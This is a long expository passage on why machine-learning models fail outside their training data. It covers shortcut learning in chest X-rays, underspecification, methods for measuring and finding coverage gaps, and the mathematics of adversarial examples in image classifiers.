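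Shortcuts can also keep working at a new hospital. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in the same NIH collection. A radiologist reviewed the missed cases and noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The data had labels for 14 diseases but not for drains, so the radiologist labelled the drains in the test images by hand. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four-fifths of the pneumothorax patients had a drain and so were already being treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a test at another hospital might well show no drop in performance.

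D'Amour and colleagues call failures of this type structural. In the development data, a patient's hospital helps predict pneumonia, so even an ideal learner with unlimited data from the same mix of patients would use it, and retraining the network would produce the same defect.

### Equal on the test, different in the gap

In the worked example, shape alone was enough to fit the data, but the model also used the background because of where training started. If gradient descent starts from the weights (0.5, −0.5) instead of (0, 0), it ends at (0.7, 0.1). The fit to the development data is again perfect, but the score on (1, −3) is now 0.4, which has the correct sign. Testing on new data from the same source cannot distinguish the two models.

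D'Amour and colleagues call it underspecification when the same procedure, run on the same data, can return many models that score about equally well on held-back data from the same source. In their simplest example, from epidemiology, the number of infected people early in an epidemic grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day when β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, and also when β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second.

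To see whether the same thing happens in real networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet. The data and code were identical, and only the random seed, which sets things such as the starting weights, differed. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. A classifier's rank on the ordinary images was almost no guide to its rank on the pixelated ones. (Pixelation also counts as a perturbation, so this result bears on sensitivity as well as on gaps.)

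Their retinal example is a clearer case of a missing value. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the development data. The copies' results differed more on this camera than on the standard test, by an amount that chance alone would produce less than once in a hundred trials. They also built 1,000 simple genetic predictors of eye pressure from a mostly British sample, each with a different selection from genetic variants that nearly always occur together. All 1,000 did about equally well on other British people, but their results varied far more on people of other backgrounds, and the correlation between their results on the two groups was only 0.135.

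Networks with equal scores may also rely on different parts of the image. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) retrained a chest X-ray network with new random seeds or a new order of examples, and its accuracy stayed at about 75%. They then used standard explanation methods to estimate how much each pixel had contributed to each answer, and measured how hard it was to tell two networks' explanations apart. Deep networks averaged about 33% on a scale where 100% means the explanations were indistinguishable. Explanation methods have errors of their own, so this is weaker evidence than a difference in accuracy.

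An underspecified failure affects only some of the models that the training procedure can return, whereas a structural failure affects all of them. Developers can therefore train several models and keep the one that performs best in the gap, but they need test data from inside the gap to identify it.

### New places and new hospitals

When a model is deployed, many features often change at once. Beery and colleagues measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when an animal passes. They used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, and trained a classifier on images that ten of the cameras took on even days. They then tested it on familiar places, using images the same ten cameras took on odd days, and on new places, using images from nine other cameras. The species were the same in all the sets and occurred in similar proportions overall.

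The classifier was wrong on 19.1% of animal images at familiar places and 41.0% at new ones. Since each location had its own mix of species, the background was a useful clue to the species, just as the hospital was a clue to pneumonia. Cropping the images to the animal removed most of the background and lowered the error rates to 8.1% at familiar places and 19.6% at new ones. The gap roughly halved, from 21.9 percentage points to 11.5, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new places. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in lighting, viewing angle and camera, since some cameras used infrared and others a white flash.

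Adding more pictures from the same places improved accuracy at new places only slightly, from 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped images from each training location to 83.4% with all of them. Programs that only had to find the animal and draw a box around it generalised much better to new places. Their mean average precision fell from about 77% to 71% on single frames, and by less than one point when they could use a whole burst of frames. One likely reason is that such a program can learn from every species at every location, so its training data shows animals against many more backgrounds than it shows bobcats. A follow-up, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019), therefore combines a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a small set of local images.

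Recent medical studies show that a model can lose much of its performance at a new hospital, or almost none. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) tested prediction models that AI agents had built for medical tasks. On sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the models kept only 41% to 63% of their score at a new hospital. On eICU, a collection of intensive-care records, they kept nearly all of it. The agents rarely looked for such problems, and checked performance by age or sex in only six of 168 valid experiments.

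*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) goes furthest towards explaining the difference. It uses data on heart-valve patients from five hospitals and treats each hospital in turn as the new one. At four of the five, the model did worse than on new patients from its development hospitals, and at all five, its errors grew as patients became less like those in the development data. When the comparison included only outside patients who resembled the development patients, the drop in performance shrank or disappeared at three of the four hospitals. The drop at those three hospitals therefore seems to have come from a gap in the kinds of patient covered. The drop at the fourth must have had another cause, perhaps an unrecorded feature.

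A known difference between sites does not always explain a drop in performance. *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026) describes a model from a single site that did much worse on clips from elsewhere. Many of those clips came from a probe of a different shape, but performance was still far below the original level when the test included only clips from the familiar probe shape.

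However, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, reports mostly small drops in performance on outside data. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for a network that tells COVID-19 from influenza on chest scans, and from 0.95 to 0.91 for a commercial prostate-cancer system. But published results may overstate how well models generalise. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8% of studies had tested their models on outside data, and the review suggests that teams with stronger models may be more inclined to do so.

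### When models get unseen combinations right

A gap in the data does not have to cause a failure. In the last step of the worked example, once the data included one picture in which shape and background disagreed, the model handled the other such combination without having seen it.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied this systematically. They made images with two properties, such as colour and shape, gave each property n possible values, and let every value appear in only k combinations during training. With n = 10 and k = 2, a network sees 20 of the 100 combinations and has to recognise both properties in the other 80. Adding more values and more combinations to the training data helped, but adding more images of the same combinations did not.

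With enough variety, the networks learned to represent a picture as the sum of two lists of numbers, one for its colour and one for its shape. Uselis and colleagues proved that, with such a representation, two combinations per value are enough for perfect results on all the rest, because the network can work out the others by adding and subtracting. For example, if it has seen a red square, a red circle and a blue square, it can get the representation of a blue circle by adding those of the blue square and the red circle, then subtracting that of the red square.

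These conditions were favourable. The images were artificial, and Uselis and colleagues used the unseen combinations to decide which version of each network to keep, which developers facing a real gap cannot do. Other results are mixed. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that networks which represent each object separately can cope when a whole range of combinations is missing, a test that had been difficult for earlier models. *COGITAO* (2025) trained vision models on 100,000 examples of simple transformations applied one after another on a small grid. The models consistently failed when familiar transformations came in new sequences. The second transformation in a sequence acts on the result of the first, so the effects may not simply add up.

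The strength of the shortcut also matters. In *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, Creager (2023) trained networks to classify coloured digits. Colour was correlated with the label in training, but the correlation was reversed in the test. Creager also made some labels wrong, which weakened the link between shape and label. When fewer than a tenth of the labels were wrong, shape predicted the label better than colour did, and ordinary training worked well despite the reversal.

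If the sum rule held for the stop-sign detector, each condition would shift the network's internal numbers by a fixed amount, whatever the other conditions were, and 16 well-chosen combinations would determine those numbers for all 1,728. But road conditions interact. A wet road at night reflects headlights and street lamps into the camera, and a detector cannot learn what that looks like from images of rain by day and dry roads at night.

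## How is a coverage gap found?

Developers have to notice that their training data has no pictures of wet roads at night before they can add any. They can look for such gaps in the data before training a model, or trace a trained model's errors back to them.

### Counting images in a grid

The most direct method is to list the conditions and count the examples of each combination. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes. They divide the day into seven periods, from early morning to night, and the weather into seven kinds: clear, and light or heavy rain, fog or snow. They also divide how much of the sign is hidden into eight steps, from 0% to 70%. This gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Developers who count the images for each one might find that they have no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning.

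Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have empty cells. They ask developers to report where the empty cells are and why these gaps do not make the model unsafe. For example, a team with no data from heavy snow could argue that its car will never drive in it.

The count depends on how finely the developers divide each dimension. With only two levels of occlusion, hidden and not hidden, the grid has 4,214 cells, and it may look full even if no sign in the data is more than a tenth hidden. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want developers to justify the levels they choose.

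Counting the values of a single feature can reveal some gaps. A model from the AI company DeepMind for detecting acute kidney failure was trained on data in which 93.6% of the patients were male. Combinations of features are harder to check because there are so many. Adding ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the road is wet or the headlights are on, would increase the 16,856 cells to more than 17 million.

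The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to cover the whole operating domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tries to meet this requirement for VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its four main variables are the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft and the time until they are closest. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32 and 60 bands respectively gives 6,144,000 combinations, over three times the 1.97 million rows of data available.

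Stefani and colleagues shrink the grid by removing combinations that cannot occur or cannot be dangerous. For example, two aircraft that are far apart in altitude a few seconds from their closest point can no longer collide. In the case study, this reasoning removed about 60% of the cells. The reduction is useful, but adding two yes-or-no features would more than reverse it. They also point out that an example in every cell is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it.

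The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the report of a two-year project for EASA, covers trials of many other ways to check whether data is complete. None was enough on its own, and all needed careful expert analysis.

### Counting pairs

Software testers have a similar problem, because a program with many settings has too many combinations to try. They instead test all the combinations of a few settings at a time. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) cites earlier findings that interactions between two, three or four components cause most software faults.

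The same idea works for data. The t-way coverage of a data set D is the share of all valid combinations of t feature values that occur in it at least once:

t-way coverage = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations in the data and Uₜ is the set of all valid ones. For t = 2, the road-sign grid has 43 × 7 pairs of sign and time, another 43 × 7 of sign and weather, 43 × 8 of sign and occlusion, 7 × 7 of time and weather, and 7 × 8 each of time and occlusion and of weather and occlusion. The total is only 1,107. With the ten extra yes-or-no features it would be 2,587, while the full grid would have over 17 million cells.

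Every image contains six pairs, so developers can cover every pair with few images. At least 344 are necessary, because each of the 43 × 8 pairs of sign and occlusion needs its own image, and 344 well-chosen images are enough. Those images fill only 2% of the cells in the full grid. A team that stops there assumes that a model which has seen every pair can handle the remaining combinations of three and four properties. This assumption held for the networks of Uselis and colleagues, which represented each property separately, and for the robots in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026). It is likely to fail if three conditions together produce something new, as darkness, rain and street lamps do.

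Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, give an example small enough to check by hand:

| Animal | Has hair | Gives birth to live young | Lives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Owl | No | No | Woods |

Three features with two values each have 12 possible pairs of values, and 10 of them occur in the data, so the 2-way coverage is 10/12, or 0.83. The two missing pairs are hairy animals that lay eggs, such as the platypus, and egg-laying animals that live in the ocean, such as most fish.

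### Comparing development with use

Coverage of all possible combinations can be misleading if many of them never occur in use. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed comparing two data sets with each other. Let S be the set of value combinations in the development data and T the set in use. The set-difference coverage is

|T minus S| / |T|,

the share of the combinations in use that the development data lacks. It is 0 if the model has seen them all and 1 if it has seen none.

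Suppose a model developed on the four animals is used in a sea with dolphins and tuna. Dolphins have the same three feature values as orcas, and tuna are hairless, lay eggs and live in the ocean. Together, the two animals have five distinct pairs of feature values. Only one pair, laying eggs and living in the ocean, is missing from the development data, so the set-difference coverage is 1/5, or 0.2.

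The fraction changes if S and T swap places. Six of the ten pairs in the development data involve hair or woods and so do not occur among the dolphins and tuna, which makes |S minus T| / |S| equal to 0.6. This reverse fraction measures how much of the development data has no counterpart in use. Several of the experiments below rely on it, although it does not measure a coverage gap.

### Do these counts predict errors?

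One early test used images of aircraft in California. SERC's *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020), a presentation from an American systems-engineering research centre, describes a model that was trained on about 22,000 images from the south of the state and did much worse on about 10,000 images from the north. Lanus and Freeman report no such drop for a model trained on the north and tested on the south. According to figures in Lanus, Lee and Freeman's slides *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2024), the southern data lacked 12% of the combinations found in the north, while the northern data lacked only 2% of those found in the south. The set difference therefore correctly predicted which model would do worse in the other region, whereas the number of images would have predicted the opposite. But this is only one comparison,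 and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, ran a larger test. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotation angles. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, the image's average darkness, and its "region". To find the regions, they used a second network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, reduced each list to a point on a square, and divided the square into 25 parts. The table gives their results for pairs of feature values. An image is "covered" if all its pairs occur in the training data and "uncovered" otherwise.

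| Rotation | Accuracy | New pairs, as share of pairs in use | Training pairs absent from use | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle the network did clearly worse on the uncovered images, so a new pair is a good sign that an individual image will be difficult. However, the share of new pairs in a whole data set is a poor guide to accuracy, because it is 7% both at 15°, where the network is nearly always right, and at 75°, where it is nearly always wrong. The reverse fraction, in the fourth column, does rise as accuracy falls, but this correlation vanished in initial experiments without the region feature, because turning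 a digit hardly changes its darkness or its loops.

The errors on covered images are more worrying. When the images were rotated by 90°, the network got only 21% of the covered ones right, although it had seen all their pairs. At 15°, only 161 of the 10,000 images were uncovered, and more than 90% of the errors were on covered images. The list of features did not include rotation, so most of the failures were in cells that appeared covered.

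Cody and Freeman looked for a better set of features with metric learning, which transforms data so that examples of different classes lie further apart. They trained three standard classifiers on ten random splits of each of six public data sets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer. They then calculated the reverse fraction separately for the test examples a classifier got right and those it got wrong, and treated a large difference between the two as a sign that errors could be anticipated. For each data set and for t = 2, 3 and 4, they compared the original features with the best of three transformations. The difference grew in 10 of the 18 comparisons, stayed the same in 5 and shrank in 3, all on the rice data.

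The study probably overstates how well coverage predicts errors. On the breast-cancer data, a classifier with 89% accuracy gets about 101 of 114 test examples right and 13 wrong. Thirteen examples contain fewer combinations than 101 do, so more of the training combinations will be missing from them even if coverage had nothing to do with the errors. This would explain why Cody and Freeman found larger differences for more accurate classifiers, which make fewer errors. They also learnt the transformations from all the data, including the test examples and their labels.

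Experiments that remove a combination on purpose give better evidence. Lanus and Freeman describe one on satellite images of aircraft. For each combination, the experimenters built a training set without it, trained a new model from scratch, and compared its results on test images with and without the combination. They kept the size of the training set and everything else about the training the same. Image resolution, landscape type and time of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and camera angle affected neither. A team with this result could drop camera angle from its grid. However, training a new model for every combination takes a lot of computation.

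Another weakness is that a combination counts as covered after appearing only once. A single example is enough to trigger a fault in ordinary software, but one image among thousands may hardly change a network. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often each combination occurred in the training data and found that uneven frequencies sometimes lowered and sometimes raised a model's performance. Adding more data did not always remove the effect. The variety of the data may matter more than its amount. In *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (2026), a study of materials for optical devices, success on unseen materials followed the number of different materials in the database rather than the number of records. However, the researchers changed other parts of their system at the same time, so this was not a controlled test.

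Labelling the examples with the most new combinations first is not always the best strategy. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) combined coverage with a measure of the model's uncertainty to decide which examples people should label. This method came first in six trials, while an established method that ignores coverage came first in seven.

### How much of future use falls in a gap?

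An empty cell matters only if it covers cases that will occur in use. Thousands of the 16,856 road-sign cells could be empty and together account for hardly any driving. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the share of future cases that will fall in cells with no examples so far. It equals the number of cells that contain exactly one example divided by the total number of examples. If 120 of 10,000 images each show a combination that no other image shows, about 1.2% of future images will show a combination absent from all 10,000.

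We can treat any image in the collection as if it were the next one to arrive. Its combination is new if no other image shares it. This is true of 120 of the 10,000 images, so the chance that the next image has a new combination is about 120/10,000.

The estimate holds only if future images come from the same source as the collection. A team that collected 10,000 images on clear days can estimate how often new combinations will appear on clear days, but not at night. The images must also be independent, which video frames are not. If a team records 100 drives and takes 100 frames from each, nearly every combination will appear in several neighbouring frames, so hardly any will appear exactly once. The estimate will then be close to zero however many combinations are missing. The team can avoid this by counting drives instead of frames. If 12 of the 100 drives contain a combination found in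 no other drive, about 12% of future drives will contain a new one.

The estimate also depends on the grid, ranging from zero with a single cell to 100% with cells so fine that every image has its own. It measures how often new combinations occur, but not how much harm they do. A rate of 1.2% is far too high if it includes most of the occasions when a child runs into the road.

### Working back from errors

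Developers can also split a finished model's test data into slices, such as all the images with fog, and compare the error rates. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that is less accurate in testing than its developers expected. The developers look through the misclassified images, find a higher failure rate in bright sunlight, and collect more sunlit images.

A high error rate alone does not show that sunlit images were scarce in the development data. Glare may simply make signs hard to see, as subtle hip fractures are hard to see on an X-ray. The developers should at least count the sunlit images they already have before they collect more. (Retraining on the new images is a further check.)

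Testing many slices also produces false alarms. Suppose a detector is equally good under all conditions, and a team tests each of the 1,107 pairs of road-sign conditions at the usual 5% significance level. About 55 pairs will look weak by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes real weaknesses easy to miss. If the detector's overall error rate is 10%, a slice of 30 images should contain about three errors, but after the correction the team can flag the slice only if it contains at least 12. A slice with a true error rate of 30% will have that many only about one time in six.

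A better method is to search for weak slices in one half of the test data and check the most suspicious ones in the other half. With 20 slices to check instead of 1,107, nine errors in 30 images are enough to confirm a weakness, and a slice with a 30% error rate will reach that number more than half the time. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of how bad each slice is, because the slices that look worst in the first half look that way partly by chance.

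### Finding slices automatically

If someone has labelled the features of every test image, a program can search for combinations that are common among the errors. *VISLIX* (2025) lists several tools that do this with methods first developed for finding frequent patterns in databases. An exhaustive search can return very many combinations, as *CASPER* (2026) notes, so such tools need a further step to remove near-duplicates.

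When nobody has labelled the features, researchers usually have a neural network turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have similar lists. A program then looks for groups of similar images that the model being tested often gets wrong. Some programs use a second network, trained on images and text, to suggest a description of each group, such as "cows on beaches". A person then has to check whether the description fits the images.

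Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that the second network has no information about how the first one reached its answers, so its descriptions may be wrong. Their method works on models that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a skin lesion, and then base the diagnosis on those predictions. It finds which concept predictions would change the wrong answers most if corrected, groups the errors by those predictions, and describes each group in terms of the same concepts. But it needs this kind of model and a list of concepts to start from. Konforti and colleagues also warn that some groups are just noise, and they rank groups by how similar the images are and by whether the model makes the same mistake on all of them.

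*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tests four of these programs, three existing ones (Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot) and its own, MCSD. MCSD links each image to its nearest neighbours and picks a set of images with both high losses and many links between them. The paper runs the programs on a public benchmark of models with known weak slices of three types. "Rare" slices have few examples in the training data, "correlation" slices are ones where the model errs because it relies on a shortcut, and "noisy" slices have many wrong labels. Each program's score is the percentage of the top ten images in its slice that belong to the known slice.

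| Program | Correlation | Rare | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Even with the best program, about four of the ten images returned for a rare slice do not belong to it. All four programs did worse on correlation slices than on noisy ones, and the best score on correlation slices was under 50%. This is a serious limitation because the weaknesses in the hospital studies were correlation slices. MCSD also found noisy slices about as easily as rare ones, so someone who finds a slice still cannot tell whether more data or better labels would help.

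A program gets credit on the benchmark only for finding slices that somebody has already labelled. Yu and colleagues point out that the benchmark may therefore overlook other patterns of failure. The scores also don't measure how many weak slices a program misses. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that this number would depend heavily on how closely a discovered slice has to match a known one, which is why most researchers report only precision.

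### Unfamiliar inputs at run time

Some gaps will remain when the model goes into service, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend that the system check for them. If developers know that a pedestrian detector works only in daylight, the car can measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark. For conditions that no simple sensor can measure, they suggest testing statistically whether an input is close to the development data, or using the model's confidence in its output. Confidence is the weaker signal, since a model can have high confidence in a wrong output when an input falls in a gap, as the two-feature model in the previous section did.

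Any such detector will miss some unfamiliar inputs and flag some familiar ones, and because unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and that 1.2% of frames are unfamiliar. In 10,000 frames, it will catch 114 of the 120 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flag 494 familiar ones. About four in five alarms will be false, so a car that braked at every alarm would be unusable. To cut the false alarms to 50, the developers would have to lower the false-alarm rate to about 0.5%, which usually means missing more unfamiliar frames.

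### Features that nobody listed

The main objection to counting is that it misses unlisted features. Lanus and Freeman concede that the conditions affecting a model may not be known in advance, and that it can be hard to tell which are present in a given image. Unlisted features mattered for the rotated digits, where most of the network's errors were on images that counted as covered. A grid of diseases, ages and hospitals would also have missed the chest drains in the pneumothorax data.

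One way to find a coverage gap is to measure the similarity between images instead of counting labels. DataEval's *Coverage*, a documentation page for a data-set checking tool, treats an image as uncovered if the data set has too few similar images. Its example is a data set with many images of cows but only one or two of cows on beaches. Counting labels would miss this gap if nobody had labelled the backgrounds. The page suggests that an image needs at least 20 to 50 similar ones to be considered covered.

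This helps find conditions that are rare in the collection but not ones that are absent, so the program can flag a cow on a beach only if the collection contains at least one such image. By default, the program marks the most isolated 1% of images as uncovered, however good the data is, so it gives developers a list of images to check, not a measure of how much is missing. The result also depends on the embedding. If the network that produces the embedding ignores small tubes in the chest, the program can't distinguish X-rays with a chest drain from those without.

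A second way to find a gap is to work back from errors, which is how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the drains. This needs no list of features, but it needs test data that includes cases where the model fails. The MLEAP Consortium recommends using both approaches, with a description of the operating domain to guide data collection and the trained model's behaviour to correct it. Any unlisted feature found among the errors should be added to the list for the next count. None of these methods will find a feature that is absent from both the development and the test data, and only data from a new place is likely to reveal it.

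Neuron coverage does not seem to need a list. It is the share of a network's internal units that respond strongly to at least one image in a data set, much as code coverage is the share of a program's lines that its tests run. Hawkins and colleagues mention two tools of this type, DeepXplore and DeepTest, as possible sources of verification evidence, but say the analogy with software is not exact.

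Neuron coverage can be high even when there is an obvious gap. For example, a network for the two-feature problem in the previous section might have four units, one for each shape and one for each background. The two familiar pictures together activate all four units, so neuron coverage is 100%, even though two of the four combinations of shape and background are missing. Neuron coverage also doesn't show what kind of picture would activate an inactive unit.

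Cody and colleagues quote two criticisms from a 2019 paper by Li, Ma, Xu and Cao. First, most of the possible patterns of activity inside a network correspond to adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to cause errors, and very few correspond to natural ones. Test images chosen to raise the coverage score may therefore be unlike the inputs the model will receive in use. Second, in initial experiments with natural images, the coverage of a test set had no correlation with the number of errors. Cody and colleagues reply that their rotated digits show such a correlation. But they counted features of the images, not the activity of units inside the network, and they accept that the first criticism may be true of tools that measure that activity. Their results support counting combinations in the data but do not refute the criticisms of neuron coverage.

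## Why can a small change to an input change the answer?

A model can also fail in conditions that its development data covers well. It may detect a stop sign in one frame but miss it when each pixel is made slightly lighter or darker, even though the two images look the same to a person. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation if someone chose it to cause an error. A random change of the same size is far less likely to cause one, and simple arithmetic explains most of the difference.

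### How tiny effects add up

Suppose a model computes a score from 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The sign of the total determines which of two answers the model gives. If a picture has a score of 1 and every pixel changes by 0.02, about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, each pixel moves the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002.

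If every change has the sign that lowers the score, the 10,000 effects of 0.0002 each add up to 2.0, so the score falls from 1 to −1 and the answer flips. If each sign is chosen at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. To flip the answer, a random change would have to lower the score by more than 1, which is over 50 times the typical movement and almost never happens.

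Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the general form of this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If each of n inputs changes by ε and the weights have average size m, choosing the sign of every change to do the most harm moves the score by εmn. Random signs move it by about εm√n if the weights are of similar size. The harmful change therefore moves the score about √n times as far, which is 100 times for 10,000 inputs and about 2,500 times for the six million numbers in a high-definition frame.

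### From chance noise to the nearest error

For a model like this one, the error rate under random noise also determines how far away the nearest error is. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel. Because the squares of the weights add up to 1, the score's standard deviation is also 0.1. If the noise causes an error 1% of the time, the original score must be 2.33 standard deviations from zero, or about 0.23.

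That score is also the picture's distance from the boundary between the two answers, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A typical noise vector has length √10,000 × 0.1 = 10, about 43 times that distance. The noisy picture usually stays on the correct side because nearly all of the movement is parallel to the boundary.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write this relation as

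distance to the nearest error = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. To double the distance from 0.23 to 0.47, developers would have to cut the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time. They then used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest, to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, a network classified a panda image as a "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of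 trials when noise with σ = 0.08 was added. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and the search found one at 0.189.

The relation fails in several cases. It fitted worst for a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on the most harmful perturbed version of each image that a search can find. This network's nearest errors were further away than its performance in noise predicted.

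A network trained adversarially on the handwritten digits in MNIST resisted small changes, but it was right on only 78.2% of images with strong Gaussian noise, while an ordinary network was right on 96.9%. Nearly all the pixels in MNIST are black or white, so a network can resist small changes by rounding each pixel to one or the other, but rounding does not help with larger noise.

A theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape bounds the distance to the nearest error from a noisy image, not a clean one. If the error rate in noise is μ, at least half of the noisy images are within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a related bound that does not need added noise, but only for a simple artificial data set.

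Adversarial errors can occur on inputs where ordinary test errors are rare. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied an artificial visual task in which the true boundary between classes was known. Ordinary test errors were mostly near that boundary, on images that people also find difficult, whereas adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. When the researchers allowed only perturbed images that could have come from the task itself, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared.

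### Are networks too linear?

The geometry does not explain why training produces models with errors so close to ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these errors to the near-linear behaviour of networks, which designers encourage because it makes training easier. They tested this with a deliberately simple attack that calculates once how the loss responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. If the loss varied irregularly from point to point, a calculation at the original image would be a poor predictor of the loss at the altered one.

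On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Adversarial training lowered the error rate to 17.9%. Training with random changes of the same size per pixel left it at 86.2%, as one would expect if the effects of random changes mostly cancel.

However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that the strict version of this explanation is false. The networks it examined consist of many linear pieces joined together, and an image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces. A path in the direction of the attack also crossed more pieces than paths in random directions. Small effects can still add up across several pieces, and the success of the one-step attack suggests that they do.

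### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Suppose the label y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. They call a feature f useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive after the most harmful perturbation allowed, and fragile if it does not. A feature that averages 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other is useful but fragile, because a change of 0.06 moves it from one class's average to the other's. Ordinary training selects only for usefulness, so networks learn both robust and fragile features.

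To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the fragile features matched the labels. They might take a picture of a dog, change it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and label it "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones with the right labels. They ran one version with the new class chosen at random and another with it determined by the original class, so that, for instance, every dog became a cat.

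| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the tiny changes must have contained information that also helps classify ordinary images. The last row is more convincing because, with fixed classes, any network that relied on the visible dog would label ordinary dogs as cats and score badly. When the classes were random, the changes might also have strengthened some robust features of the new class.

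According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups that were at first sceptical of this result later replicated and extended it. The result also helps explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features.

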